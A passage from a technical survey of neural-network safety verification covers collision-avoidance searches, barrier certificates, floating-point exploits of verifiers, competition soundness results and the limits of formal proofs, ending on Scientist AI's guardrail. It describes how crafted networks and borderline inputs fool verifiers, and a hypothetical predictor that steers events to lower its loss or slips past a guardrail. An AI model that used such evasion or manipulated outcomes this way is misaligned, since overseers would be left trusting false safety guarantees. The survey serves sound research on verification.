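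This proof applies to a system that rounds the state before running the networks. The original system does not round, so a network may give a different advisory at the true state than at the nearest grid state. Bak and Tran therefore replay each collision on the original networks. If the replay produces no collision, they make the grid finer and search again. They prove that this process eventually either finds a collision in the original system or proves some rounded version safe. Proving a rounded version safe would not establish whether the original system is safe.

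### The collisions they found

The search usually took less than a minute to find a collision, and the replays confirmed collisions on the original networks.

In one case the aircraft flies at 140 feet per second and the intruder at 1,113. The system commands a right turn at the first time step with the intruder in range, but 56 seconds later the two are 309 feet apart, which counts as a near collision. Calculations from the starting positions in the paper show that straight flight would also have led to a near collision, at about 493 feet. Bak and Tran suggest a longer range, which would probably require retraining the networks, or an additional advisory not to turn.

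In a more troubling case, the intruder approaches from behind at 1,100 feet per second, while the aircraft, flying at 114 feet per second, is already moving away from the intruder's path. For seven seconds the system reports no conflict. It then commands a right turn and keeps the aircraft turning right until, 54 seconds later, the two are 253 feet apart. The safety system caused this collision, because by the same kind of calculation the two would have passed about 4,260 feet apart if both had flown straight.

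Neither case contradicts φ3. In the first, the system commands a turn, and in the second, the intruder is behind the aircraft, where φ3 does not apply.

A third case lasts 159 seconds and has a much slower intruder, flying at 390 feet per second. The networks receive the intruder's direction as an angle between −180 and 180 degrees. When the intruder passes directly behind the aircraft, this angle jumps from one end of the range to the other, although the aircraft have hardly moved. At that moment the advisory changes from a weak left turn to a strong right turn, which Bak and Tran consider the likely cause of the collision. Proving that the network's output changes only gradually with its input would not have exposed the problem, because the input itself jumps.

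Engineers often evaluate collision-avoidance systems by simulating many encounters and comparing the number of near collisions with and without the system. The second case illustrates how a system can cause a few collisions and still score well on this measure because it prevents many others.

These findings concern the networks of an early prototype. Bak and Tran did not run the search on the original table, so their results do not show how much of the problem comes from the compression and how much from the advisories the networks copied.

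### A restricted proof and 300 million simulations

Many of the collisions involved a slow aircraft and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran repeated the search on a finer grid with the aircraft's speed limited to 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. This search proved the rounded system safe after checking 3.7 million cells in about 32 minutes. An earlier proof by Julian and Kochenderfer, for a simpler relative of ACAS Xu, fixed both speeds and took 227 hours of processor time. With the same fixed speeds, Bak and Tran's method took about a minute on larger networks.

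The restriction on speed is necessary. The rounded system was unsafe for speeds from 950 to 1,000 feet per second, and a finer grid revealed a collision with the original networks at 964 feet per second. In that case, the aircraft start at different altitudes and are 498.5 feet apart when they lose vertical separation, just inside the 500-foot limit.

The proof for fast aircraft does not apply to the original networks, but it would cover the program running on the aircraft if an engineer built the rounding into that program. The system would then behave like a large lookup table. Bak and Tran recommend this for certification and expect only a small loss of performance.

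Bak and Tran also tested whether ordinary simulation would have found the collisions. Developers had evaluated the networks on 1.5 million simulated encounters, so Bak and Tran ran batches of that size under their own ideal assumptions, drawing starting conditions evenly from the whole operating range. They ran 100 batches with both aircraft at the same altitude and 100 with the vertical separation shrinking.

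At the same altitude, a batch contained 17.07 unsafe encounters on average, or about one in every 88,000 encounters. With shrinking separation, the average was 0.07, or seven in 150 million. If unsafe encounters occur independently, a tester who ran one batch with shrinking separation would have had about a 93 percent chance of seeing none.

The simulations also showed too narrow a range of dangerous speeds. In the unsafe encounters at the same altitude, the aircraft's own speed averaged 133 feet per second and the intruder's averaged 998. (One sentence in the paper swaps the slow and fast aircraft.) The highest own speed was 452, while the backward search found a collision at 882. The lowest intruder speed was 928, compared with 390 in the search. An engineer with only the simulations might have concluded that the system was safe whenever the aircraft's own speed was above 500 feet per second.

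### Barrier certificates

The backward search has to follow each path second by second. A barrier certificate can prove safety for all future time without following any path. It is a function B of the system's state that separates the starting states from the unsafe ones, with a boundary that the system cannot cross in the dangerous direction. Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, use this version for a system that moves according to x′ = f(x):

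1. B(x) > 0 at every unsafe state.
2. B(x) ≤ 0 at every starting state.
3. ∇B(x) · f(x) < 0 at every state where B(x) = 0.

The expression in the third condition is the rate at which B changes as the system moves, so B must be falling wherever B is zero.

Suppose a path led from a starting state to an unsafe one. Along it, B would change continuously from zero or less to a positive value, so there would be a last moment at which B was zero. B would be positive from then on, so it could not have been falling at that moment. This contradicts the third condition, so no such path exists.

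For example, suppose a system has one variable x, with x′ = −x, so x always moves toward zero. It starts between −1 and 1, and states above 2 or below −2 are unsafe. Let B(x) = x² − 2.25. B is more than 1.75 at the unsafe states and at most −1.25 at the starting states. It is zero at x = 1.5 and x = −1.5, where its rate of change is 2x · (−x) = −2x² = −4.5. All three conditions hold, which proves that the system is safe forever without solving the equation of motion.

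Only the third condition involves the motion. For x′ = x, where x moves away from zero, the first two conditions still hold. But the rate of change at the boundary is +4.5, and a trajectory starting at x = 1 reaches x = 2 after about 0.7 time units.

### A loss that proves safety when it reaches zero

Researchers may not know a suitable B for a complicated system, so they train a neural network to be the certificate, using a loss that penalizes violations of the three conditions. Kranzlmüller and colleagues designed such a loss, which must be nonnegative for a safety proof to hold.

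Their loss uses bounds on the network's output over whole sets of states instead of its values at individual points. It has three terms:

L₁ = max(0, ε − lower bound of B over the unsafe states)

L₂ = max(0, upper bound of B over the starting states)

L₃ = sum of max(0, ε + upper bound of the rate of change of B)

The sum in L₃ runs over small regions that together contain every state where B is zero. The small positive constant ε makes the strict inequalities hold.

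Each term is nonnegative, so if L₁ + L₂ + L₃ = 0, every term is zero. When L₁ is zero, the lower bound of B over the unsafe states is at least ε, so B is positive at all of them. When L₂ is zero, B is at most zero at every starting state. When L₃ is zero, B is falling everywhere on its boundary. The network is then a barrier certificate, and the system is safe.

The one-variable system x′ = −x shows how this works. Let the certificate have the form B(x) = x² − c, with c as its only parameter, and limit the state to the range from −3 to 3. For positive c and exact bounds, the loss is

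L(c) = max(0, c − 4 + ε) + max(0, 1 − c) + max(0, ε − 2c)

With ε = 0.01, the loss at c = 0.5 is 0.5, because B is positive at the starting states near 1 and −1. The slope there is −1, so gradient descent with a step size of 1/4 reaches c = 1 in two steps. The loss is exactly zero for every c from 1 to 3.99.

Without the cutoffs at zero, the three terms at c = 0.5 would be −3.49, 0.5 and −0.99. Their sum would be −3.98, because the other two terms would outweigh the 0.5 from the violated condition.

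In this example, a small positive loss does not prove that the system is safe. At c = 0.999 the loss is only 0.001, but B is slightly positive at the starting state x = 1, so the second condition fails and B cannot be used to prove safety, even though the system is safe.

The bounds must also cover every state in each set. A loss computed on sampled points can miss a violation, as it can with physics-informed networks. Suppose we check the three conditions for the unsafe system x′ = x only at multiples of 0.1. With B(x) = x² − 2.4, the first two conditions hold. B is zero at about 1.549 and −1.549, which lie between grid points, so the third condition is never checked. The loss is zero, although the system moves from 1 into the unsafe region.

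Most earlier methods train on sampled points, so they need a separate verifier afterwards. If the verifier finds a violation, training resumes with that point added, and this repeats until a candidate passes. Kranzlmüller and colleagues replace this cycle with a single training run that stops when the loss reaches zero.

### How the bounds affect training

Exact bounds are rarely available for a neural network. Kranzlmüller and colleagues pass sets of states through the network layer by layer, using zonotopes, a family of symmetric shapes that includes boxes. At each nonlinear layer, the program computes a zonotope that contains every possible output and usually some impossible ones. The bounds are therefore correct but loose, so the loss can stay positive even for a valid certificate.

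For example, B(x) = x² − 2.25 is zero only at 1.5 and −1.5. If the program encloses both points in the single interval from −1.5 to 1.5, then 2x lies between −3 and 3 and −x lies between −1.5 and 1.5, so the interval bound on their product is 4.5. The third term of the loss is then 4.51, even though B is a valid certificate. Enclosing each point in its own short interval brings the term to zero. The program therefore splits the state space and discards regions that cannot contain a zero of B.

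On 13 test systems with two to nine variables, the method found a certificate in all ten runs for each system, and its average time ranged from 0.5 to 19 seconds depending on the system. FOSSIL, a tool that alternates training and verification, succeeded in 70 percent of runs on one six-variable system and 80 percent on an eight-variable one. The paper's table shows that FOSSIL was faster on four of the systems, including one where it took 0.1 seconds and the new method took 19, although the paper describes FOSSIL as consistently slower.

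Those success rates come from settings chosen separately for each system, and other settings often failed. On one system with three variables, a network with one hidden layer never reached zero loss in ten runs with a coarse enclosure of the boundary, but always did with a finer one. On another system, a network with a single linear layer failed in all 40 runs, each limited to 10,000 passes. Kranzlmüller and colleagues prove what zero loss implies, but not that training will reach it. Gradient descent can stop short of a minimum even where one exists, so the system may still be safe when training fails.

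The proof also assumes that f describes the real system. Suppose a steady push w, such as wind, changes the true motion of the one-variable system to x′ = −x + w. With w = 2.5, a start at x = 1 passes 2 after about 1.1 time units. The loss is still zero, because it was computed with x′ = −x. The certificate B(x) = x² − 2.25 remains valid for smaller errors. At x = 1.5 its rate of change is 3(w − 1.5), which is negative for any w below 1.5, and at x = −1.5 the rate is negative for any w above −1.5. An engineer who can bound the error in the model can check whether the certificate still holds.

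A certificate covers only motion inside the state space its designers chose. In one of the 13 test systems, every path leaves that space within about 0.4 time units, and the theorem guarantees nothing after that.

### Network and physics in one formula

Verifiers built for open-loop properties can also help to prove closed-loop safety if the formula they check includes the physics. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how to do this with one of the leading verifiers. An engineer combines the controller, the equations of motion and a candidate certificate into a single function F, built so that F(x) > 0 expresses the required condition. For a given box of states, the verifier computes a linear function that lies below F throughout the box. If the linear function is positive everywhere in the box, so is F. Otherwise the verifier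 splits the box and tries again on the parts, processing tens of thousands of them in parallel on a graphics processor.

The verifier checks only one step of the system. The certificate theorem extends the result to all later steps, because the condition holds throughout the region and so applies again at every state the system reaches within it.

Without a certificate, a tool can compute all the states the system might reach over a fixed number of steps. The main difficulty is that errors build up. Suppose the state x lies between −1 and 1, the controller outputs u = −x/2, and the next state is x + u. The true next state lies between −0.5 and 0.5. But if a tool bounds the controller's output separately, it uses only the fact that u lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so its range for x + u is −1.5 to 1.5. After ten steps the computed range extends to about 58 in each direction, while the true state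 is within 0.001 of zero.

In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) reduce this problem by treating the network and the physics over several steps as one large computation, which tracks how later states depend on earlier ones. Where the bounds are too loose, their program, CLIPPER, splits the range of a state or of a neuron's input and bounds each part separately.

CLIPPER was tested on 12 problems from a 2025 verification competition, with up to 12 state variables and 50 time steps. In four, sampled runs indicated that the system does not meet its specification. CLIPPER proved the specification in six of the other eight. None of the tools in the comparison solved the remaining two, a quadrotor and a spacecraft docking task. The established tool CORA solved two fewer problems than CLIPPER overall, but was faster on three and often gave tighter bounds.

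These proofs apply to a fixed number of steps and to simplified physics in which the state moves in a straight line during each time step. They do not show that the system stays safe after those steps, or that its real motion between steps is safe. ACAS Xu was not among the test problems.

### Certificates for thousands of variables

Splitting the state space into boxes becomes impractical when there are many variables. With only ten intervals per variable, 1,000 variables give 10¹⁰⁰⁰ boxes. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) avoids this for monotone systems, in which raising any part of the state or of an outside disturbance never lowers any part of the next state. In some traffic models, for example, more cars on one stretch of road never lead to fewer cars on another.

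Their discrete-time certificates are also monotone. The third condition becomes a rule that if B is at or below a chosen level now, it must also be at or below that level after the next step. Within a box of states, the upper corner and the largest disturbance together produce the largest possible next state, and B is largest at that next state. One simulator run from that corner therefore bounds B for the whole box, even though a box in 1,000 dimensions has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ corners.

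Alavi and colleagues prove that a monotone system is safe under all allowed disturbances exactly when a monotone certificate exists. The theorem requires that every state above an unsafe one also be unsafe, for example when congestion past some threshold counts as failure. Under further assumptions about the boxes, the number of simulator runs grows in proportion to the number of variables. They report certificates for a traffic network with 1,000 variables and an oscillator network with 13,659.

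The existence theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find the certificate, and Alavi and colleagues claim a valid proof only when their algorithm finishes successfully. Because the equations of motion are unknown and only a simulator is available, the method also assumes that the system is monotone, usually based on knowledge of the physics. If the real system is not monotone, a single simulation run no longer bounds the whole box.

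### Open-loop properties that do imply safety

An open-loop property can guarantee closed-loop safety if there is a proof that it is strong enough. *Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) gives such a proof for a network that chooses doses of the antibiotic vancomycin. Too much of the drug can damage the kidneys, so its concentration in the blood must never exceed a limit C_safe.

They use a standard model of how the body absorbs and eliminates a drug. After a dose D, the concentration it contributes at time t is

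C(D, t) = D · k_a / (V(k_a − k_e)) · (e^(−k_e t) − e^(−k_a t))

where k_a and k_e are the rates of absorption and elimination and V is the volume in which the drug spreads. The contribution rises to a peak and then falls. The height of the peak is proportional to the dose, so it equals K · D for some constant K. If k_a is 1 per hour and k_e is 0.1, for instance, the peak comes after about 2.6 hours and K is about 0.77/V.

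The network f must satisfy this property for every concentration c from zero to C_safe:

c + K · f(c) ≤ C_safe

The property involves only one run of the network and is linear in the network's output, so an ordinary verifier can check it. Sirman and colleagues prove in the proof assistant Rocq that it keeps the concentration within the limit, C_safe, after any number of doses, provided the interval between doses is at least as long as a dose takes to peak. The contributions of all earlier doses are then already falling when a new dose is due, so the total from that point on is at most the current concentration plus the new dose's peak. The property keeps this sum at or below C_safe. The concentration is therefore within the limit when the next dose is due, and the same argument applies again. For example, if the limit is 20 units and the current concentration is 12, the next dose may add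 at most 8 at its peak.

Sirman and colleagues mention a related approach, VerSAILLE, which Teuber and colleagues demonstrated on airborne collision avoidance. It starts from a set of control actions already proved safe for all time and uses it to derive a property that a network must satisfy. The safety guarantee then holds for any network with that property. Such a property comes from a proof about the whole system, whereas φ3 describes a sensible advisory in one situation.

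How well the dosing theorem protects a real patient depends on how accurately it models that patient. If the true volume V is 20 percent smaller than the proof assumes, every dose raises the concentration by 25 percent more than predicted. A dose that should add 8 units then adds 10, and a patient at 12 units ends up at 22, above the limit. Sirman and colleagues acknowledge that their model is simplified. They trained the network on data from 50 simulated patients and did not evaluate how well it treats infections. The property sets no minimum effective dose, so a controller that gave almost no drug would also satisfy it.

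The theorem as the paper states it also leaves out any drug remaining from earlier treatment. It uses the patient's initial concentration to choose the first dose, but the total it bounds includes only the doses the controller gives. The argument could include the leftover drug if its concentration only falls after treatment starts, but a patient who swallowed a dose an hour earlier may still be absorbing it.

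## What a checked proof covers: arithmetic, verifiers and formal statements

The safety proofs for controllers treat the network as a function of real numbers, and most rely on a program, called a verifier, to check a formula that an engineer wrote. But computers round numbers, verifiers have bugs like other software, and the formula may not express what the engineer meant. For any of these reasons, a "proved" safety claim can be false.

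### Rounding can reverse a proved result

The common 32-bit format stores about seven significant digits. Near 100 million, neighbouring numbers in this format are 8 apart, so a computer that adds 1 to 10⁸ rounds the result back to 10⁸. In 32-bit arithmetic, therefore,

(10⁸ + 1) − 10⁸ = 0

although the exact answer is 1. Subtracting 10⁸ from 10⁸ first and then adding 1 gives the right answer, so the result depends on the order of the operations.

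The same thing can happen inside a network. Suppose the first layer computes ReLU(x + 10⁸), the second subtracts 10⁸, and the input x lies between 1 and 3. The ReLU has no effect because its input is always positive, so in exact arithmetic the output is x, and a verifier can correctly prove that it is at least 1. But a program using 32-bit floating point outputs 0 for all of these inputs. The 64-bit format handles this network correctly but fails in the same way with 10¹⁷ in place of 10⁸.

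Real networks rarely contain such extreme numbers. But they add up many rounded products, so the last digits of their outputs depend on the software and hardware. These differences matter when a proof relies on a very small margin.

Jia and Rinard (2020) tested two verifiers, MIPVerify and CROWN, in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*. MIPVerify is complete, meaning that it should either prove a property or produce a counterexample, given enough time. CROWN is incomplete because the bounds it computes may be too loose to prove or disprove the property.

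The property was robustness, meaning that changing each pixel of an image by at most ε never changes the network's classification. The margin is the score of the original class minus the highest score of any other class. MIPVerify searches for the smallest margin over all allowed changes and reports the image as robust if that margin is positive. Its solver uses 64-bit numbers, while the networks in the experiment used 32-bit numbers.

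Jia and Rinard took 32 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and ran the networks with five different programs for the convolutional layers, for a total of 320 cases. In 82 of them, they found an allowed change that altered the classification, although MIPVerify had "proved" that none existed. They succeeded in 32 of 64 cases with the Winograd method, a fast way to compute convolutions that has larger rounding errors, and in 8 to 18 of 64 with each of the other four programs.

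The researchers first adjusted each image's brightness until MIPVerify only just accepted it, so these figures are not failure rates for ordinary images. Such borderline images exist for any continuous network that is robust on some image of a class and does not put every image in that class. The smallest margin changes continuously from one image to another, so between an image where it is positive and one where it is negative, it takes every tiny positive value. When the margin is small enough, the rounding error can exceed it. In 18 cases, running the network on the nearly worst image that MIPVerify had supplied was enough to contradict its claim. A camera would seldom produce a borderline image by chance, but an attacker can search for one.

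CROWN verified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the brightness-adjusted ones, because its loose bounds happened to leave a safety margin. Jia and Rinard could still make it fail by designing the network. To save time, verifiers such as CROWN merge neighbouring layers when the ReLUs between them are always active, and the merged layer rounds differently from the separate ones. In the small network above, merging cancels the two copies of 10⁸ in advance and leaves exactly x. A company that accepts outside networks because a verifier approved them would be exposed to this problem.

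### Modelling the rounding

Jia and Rinard reject the fix of proving slightly more than is claimed, such as verifying changes of up to 0.1 and claiming robustness only up to 0.09999, because it guarantees nothing. In some networks, the true and claimed limits can be much further apart than this margin, and a network's designer can scale up the rounding errors in its scores.

They recommend modelling the rounding conservatively. The verifier keeps a lower and an upper bound for every number, rounding the lower bound down and the upper bound up. In the small network, the first layer then has bounds of 10⁸ and 10⁸ + 8, and the output has bounds of 0 and 8. The verifier correctly fails to prove that the output is positive, since the program outputs 0.

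These bounds must hold for the program that will run. Adding the numbers in a different order or using a lower-precision chip can produce errors that exceed them. Jia and Rinard therefore ask developers to state which implementations their guarantees cover.

Another remedy is to make the network's numbers coarse enough that rounding corrects the errors. If every exact sum is a multiple of 0.01 and the computer's error is always below 0.005, then rounding to the nearest multiple of 0.01 recovers the exact sum. The verifier and the network then compute the same values. This restricts the network, however, and in 2020 researchers had studied how to train such networks much less than how to train ordinary ones.

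Verifiers still differ in how they treat rounding. In Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, the developers of the verifier PyRAT claim that it accounts for rounding on ordinary processors, but do not claim this for graphics processors. The developers of alpha-beta-CROWN, which won the competition, list 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic as options but do not claim in that paper that it accounts for rounding.

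### Networks with planted counterexamples

Finding ordinary bugs in a verifier is difficult because nobody knows the right answer to the hardest test problems. In the 2023 competition, the verifier Marabou marked every property in a set of vision transformer problems as proved, and no other entrant could find a counterexample. The results later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver.

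Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, avoid this difficulty by training networks to have known counterexamples. They choose a random input and a second input within the allowed distance of it, then train the network to classify the two differently. Any verifier that "proves" the network robust around the first input is therefore wrong.

The counterexample must also be hard to find. Most verifiers begin with a quick attack, a search that follows the network's gradients towards a wrong answer. If the attack succeeds, the verifier reports a violation and never runs the part that constructs proofs, which is the part under test. Zhou and colleagues therefore combine two losses:

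- One loss pushes the network to misclassify the planted input, but stops pushing once the wrong class leads by 0.01.
- The other trains the network to resist attacks everywhere else, using the attacks from the last 300 rounds of training as well as the newest.

Both parts were necessary. In four test settings, an average of 5.8 to 10 of 10 counterexamples stayed hidden with the 0.01 limit, compared with at most 1.2 without it. When training used only the newest attack, none stayed hidden. In the two networks the researchers examined more closely, the planted inputs were on average less than 0.001 away from correctly classified inputs.

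Zhou and colleagues discarded every counterexample that stronger attacks could find, which left 206 hidden ones in 26 small networks. They added 260 ordinary problems so that developers could not assume every property was false.

Three verifiers failed the test by reporting false properties as proved. Alpha-beta-CROWN and NeuralSAT, in one of their two modes, did this for all ten false properties in two networks with average pooling, which replaces each small patch of an image with its average. Marabou's 2023 version did it for 29 of 30 false properties in one tanh network and two vision transformers. PyRAT and Marabou's 2024 version reported no false properties as proved, though neither supported the transformers.

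The first two verifiers failed because both used auto_LiRPA, a software library that gave wrong bounds without warning when the pooling window moved by a distance other than its own width. Their agreement was therefore poor evidence that either was right. The library's developers have since fixed the error. The cause of Marabou's errors is unknown, though its developers suspect the connection to an external solver.

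Passing SoundnessBench is much weaker evidence than failing it, because a verifier with a serious fault can still pass. Zhou and colleagues deliberately damaged alpha-beta-CROWN and NeuralSAT to see what the benchmark would catch. On four networks, they had to make the input range and the internal bounds at least 26 percent too narrow before either verifier made a false claim. In another test, the damaged verifiers randomly skipped some of the smaller cases into which they had split a problem, and made no false claim until they skipped at least 38 percent of the new cases at each step.

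### Contradictory answers in the competitions

The annual verification competition added a version of SoundnessBench in 2025. Entrants earn 10 points for a correct answer and lose 150 for an incorrect one. Because the organizers usually do not know the right answer, they count a claimed proof as wrong only if another entrant supplies a counterexample that the organizers confirm by running the network.

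Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe all 50 properties in that year's version as false. The results under the strictest scoring rule were:

| Verifier | Counterexamples reported | Properties "proved" | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| alpha-beta-CROWN | 50 | 0 | 500 |
| NeuralSAT | 30 | 12 | 420 |
| CORA | 0 | 18 | 180 |

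If the description is right, all 30 claimed proofs were wrong, but each earned 10 points and none brought a penalty.

Rounding probably explains this. The organizers found that some counterexamples violated a property on one computer but not on another, so they rescored the competition, accepting counterexamples that missed by up to 0.000001. Across the main group of benchmarks, NeuralSAT's count of incorrect results then rose by 12 and CORA's by 18, the same as the number of proofs each had claimed on SoundnessBench.

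The tolerance had an even larger effect on 200 problems about CIFAR-100, an image dataset with 100 classes. Under the strict rule, a verifier called NNV came first with 190 reported proofs, while alpha-beta-CROWN received credit for counterexamples to 29 properties. Those 219 answers covered at most 200 problems, so the two verifiers must have contradicted each other on at least 19, and both received full credit. With the tolerance, NNV had 19 incorrect answers and came last with −1,140 points. Its developers state that one of its methods gives only probabilistic guarantees, but Kaulen and colleagues do not say whether that method produced the incorrect answers.

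Alpha-beta-CROWN had no incorrect results in the main group under either rule. Its perfect score on SoundnessBench deserves some caution because the verifier's own team proposed the benchmark. Alpha-beta-CROWN, NeuralSAT and CORA all correctly solved 100 other problems with known answers, which encode logical formulas as networks, 50 with a counterexample and 50 without.

A tolerance can also cause a correct proof to be penalized. Suppose a property requires an output above 0 and the smallest possible output is 0.0000005. The property is true, but with a tolerance of 0.000001, the input that gives this output counts as a counterexample.

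For the 2026 competition, which ended in July, Ladner and colleagues therefore changed the rule. A counterexample now counts against other entrants only if its input satisfies the limits exactly and the network violates the property exactly when run on a fixed version of the reference software. If the output falls short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the entrant who found it receives full points and nobody else loses any, so two contradictory answers can both earn full points. The organizers acknowledge that their reference software rounds too, so the rule makes borderline verdicts repeatable but doesn't establish what is true in exact arithmetic.

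SoundnessBench grew to 60 problems on two networks that year, and its description no longer includes the claim that every property is false. In the overall competition, alpha-beta-CROWN came first and a newcomer, vibecheck, came second. Vibecheck's developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. The overall ranking adds up points from many benchmarks, so a high place mainly reflects how many problems a verifier solves and doesn't show that the verifier is sound.

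Kaulen and colleagues say a longer-term goal is to require every verifier to output a proof that a separate program can check. Users would then have to trust a small checker instead of a large, fast and frequently changing verifier. The proof would still apply only to the statement given to the checker, and that statement might describe a network computed in exact arithmetic.

### What a proof assistant checks

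A proof assistant is a program that checks mathematical proofs written in a formal language. In Lean, a widely used one, the author writes the definitions, the theorem and the proof, and a small core program confirms that every step follows from the rules of logic. The core program does not check whether the theorem means what its name or the surrounding text suggests.

For example, suppose a paper defines the "safety loss" of a system as the squared difference between the harm it causes and an allowed limit. The authors could state and prove in Lean that this loss is never negative:

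```
theorem safety_loss_nonneg (harm limit : ℝ) :
    0 ≤ (harm - limit)^2 := sq_nonneg (harm - limit)
```

The whole proof is the part after the last `:=`, which applies a library theorem that the square of a real number is at least zero. The proof would work equally well if "harm" and "limit" were named "height" and "width".

The theorem holds even for a system that causes 100 units of harm when the limit is 1, where the loss is 9,801. The proof also does not reveal a flaw in the definition of the loss. A system that causes no harm has a loss of 1, the same as one that causes 2 units, because the square penalizes falling below the limit as much as exceeding it by the same amount. "We have formally verified the safety loss" would be accurate only in the sense that the Lean file proves a certain square is nonnegative.

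A theorem about safety would have to show that no path leads from an allowed starting state to an unsafe one, as the theorem behind barrier certificates does. A reader still has to check that the definitions match the real machine.

### Hypotheses and definitions that mislead

A theorem can also mislead in a less obvious way, by having hypotheses that nothing satisfies. For example, a convex loss that is bounded above on the whole parameter space must be constant, so Lean would accept a proof that any system trained with a non-constant loss of this kind is safe. The theorem is true, but it applies to no system because no such loss exists. Authors can guard against this by also proving that at least one realistic example meets the hypotheses.

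Library conventions can also change the meaning of a statement. In Mathlib, the main library of mathematics for Lean, dividing by zero gives zero, so the average loss over an empty dataset is zero. Mathlib's standard integral is also zero for functions that have no finite integral. A loss that equals 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on has an infinite average, because each possibility adds 1. But the standard integral gives it an expected loss of 0, so a theorem that its expected loss is below 0.01 would be correct in Lean. The author can prevent this by adding the hypothesis that the average is finite or by using another Mathlib integral that allows infinite values.

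A formal statement can also omit part of the situation. The vancomycin theorem that Sirman and colleagues checked in Rocq, for example, leaves out any drug remaining from earlier treatment. A proof assistant cannot detect this omission because nothing in the file refers to the remaining drug.

In machine learning, the hardest premise to justify is often statistical. Suppose a paper claims that a network's expected loss is at most 0.05. Its Lean proof might assume that the training loss is at most 0.02 and that the expected loss exceeds the training loss by at most 0.03. Lean then checks only that 0.02 and 0.03 add up to 0.05. The hard part is justifying the second assumption, which depends on how the data were collected, how many examples there are and how flexible the network is.

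A proof that relies on a statistical assumption is acceptable if the authors list the assumption as a hypothesis, explain that Lean did not prove it, and give the evidence for it separately. Lean can print the axioms a proof depends on, including the placeholder for unfinished steps. But that list does not include assumptions written into the theorem as hypotheses, so readers also need to examine the theorem statement.

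The Lean-checked theorems by Furman and colleagues on tree tensor networks assume that the network can represent the target exactly. They concern the expected loss, so they do not address how well a finite sample represents the full distribution.

### What formalization adds

Despite these limits, formal proofs can prevent serious mistakes. Adam's convergence proof, for example, wrongly treated some coefficients as nonnegative. Lean would have required a proof that they were, which was impossible because some were negative. Formalizing Jakhmola's claim about almost all network architectures would have exposed a similar problem, because the claim needs a determinant to be nonzero almost everywhere, and for some networks that determinant is zero everywhere.

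Once Lean has accepted a fifty-page proof, a reviewer can concentrate on the definitions, hypotheses and conclusion, which may take up only one or two pages. If a definition later changes, Lean will show which proofs no longer work.

The main objection to formal proofs is that they can take much longer to write than ordinary ones, and the time might be better spent testing the system or finding out whether the proof's assumptions hold. The label "machine-checked" can also give a trivial theorem more authority than it deserves. Authors may be tempted to formalize the easy algebra and leave the doubtful premise in the text, which the software doesn't check.

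Reviewers can test a formal statement much as SoundnessBench tests a verifier, by checking whether it holds for a system they know to be unsafe. The safety-loss theorem holds for that system, so it cannot be evidence of safety. A useful safety theorem would have at least one hypothesis that the unsafe system fails, and reviewers could then ask for evidence that the real system meets that hypothesis.

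## Safety theorems for AI predictors and language models

Some recent theorems are about the safety of AI systems that answer questions in ordinary language. Reviewers can test these theorems the same way as the safety-loss theorem.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) prove the most ambitious of these theorems in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They worry that systems trained to imitate or please people may pick up goals nobody specified. They propose Scientist AI, a design built around a Predictor that forecasts what people and machines will do but has no goals of its own. The paper describes requirements for such a system and reports no experiments.

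### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

The Predictor, Q, takes a statement and some context and returns the probability that the statement is true. Its training data separate facts from claims. For example, one record might state that the Flat Earth Society's website claimed in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. The record is true because the website made the claim. Q has to estimate separately, from all the data, the probability that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward.

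Q is trained to match the Bayesian posterior P_n, the probabilities that Bayes' rule gives from a prior and n records. The loss J must be nonnegative, and it can be zero only if Q agrees with P_n on every question.

A guardrail then checks each answer before release. It uses Q to estimate the probability of a specified harm H if the system releases the answer and if it withholds it. If release would raise the estimated log-odds of H by a threshold α or more, the system gives no answer. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1−p)), so for a rare harm an increase of 2.3 makes the harm about ten times as likely.

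Training must also ignore the effects that predictions have on the world. Bengio and colleagues illustrate the danger with a number z that moves up or down by one at each step. The probability of moving up equals the published forecast, as long as the forecast is between 1/4 and 3/4, so every forecast in that range is correct. If developers scored these forecasts against the next step using the usual logarithmic loss, a forecast of 1/2 would have an average loss of 0.69, while a forecast of 1/4 or 3/4 would have 0.56. Training would therefore favour predictors that push z as strongly as possible in one direction, because its next step is then easier to predict.

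The design rules out any training signal or choice of model that depends on the effects of deployed predictions. A formal version, called consequence-invariance, requires training to treat any two futures the same way if they are indistinguishable under the prior. In the example, left and right are mirror images, so a predictor with this symmetry cannot steer z toward 5 from both sides. Bengio and colleagues point out that it can still steer z toward 0, which is its own mirror image.

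### Two predictors with the same loss

If training brought the loss J to exactly zero, Q would equal P_n. But at any positive loss, we can't tell from the loss alone whether a predictor is harmless or dangerous.

Suppose J is the average squared difference between Q and P_n over a million questions. A predictor that is wrong by 0.0009 on every question has a loss of 0.00000081, and so does one that is wrong by 0.9 on a single question and exactly right on the rest. That single question could be one that a guardrail uses to decide whether to release an answer. Suppose P_n puts the probability of harm at 0.901 if the system releases the answer and at 0.001 if it doesn't. The first predictor gives almost the same probabilities, so the guardrail blocks the answer. The second gives 0.001 in both cases, so the guardrail lets the answer through.

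The design requires safety questions to have a minimum share of the training weight. This doesn't remove the problem, because the two losses are still equal if half of the million questions concern safety.

Bengio and colleagues therefore ask how common dangerous predictors are among those with similar losses. They call a predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail raises the log-odds of H by more than a limit, A_safe, compared with a system that never answers. For example, if H has a one-in-a-million probability when the system never answers and A_safe is 2.3, a predictor is dangerous if it raises that probability above about one in 100,000.

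### The bound and its proof

The theorem divides the range of possible losses into bands of equal width and uses two numbers:

- R is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band when predictors have only their random starting parameters.
- C is the largest factor by which training multiplies that fraction within a band.

At every step of training,

probability that the predictor is dangerous ≤ C · R

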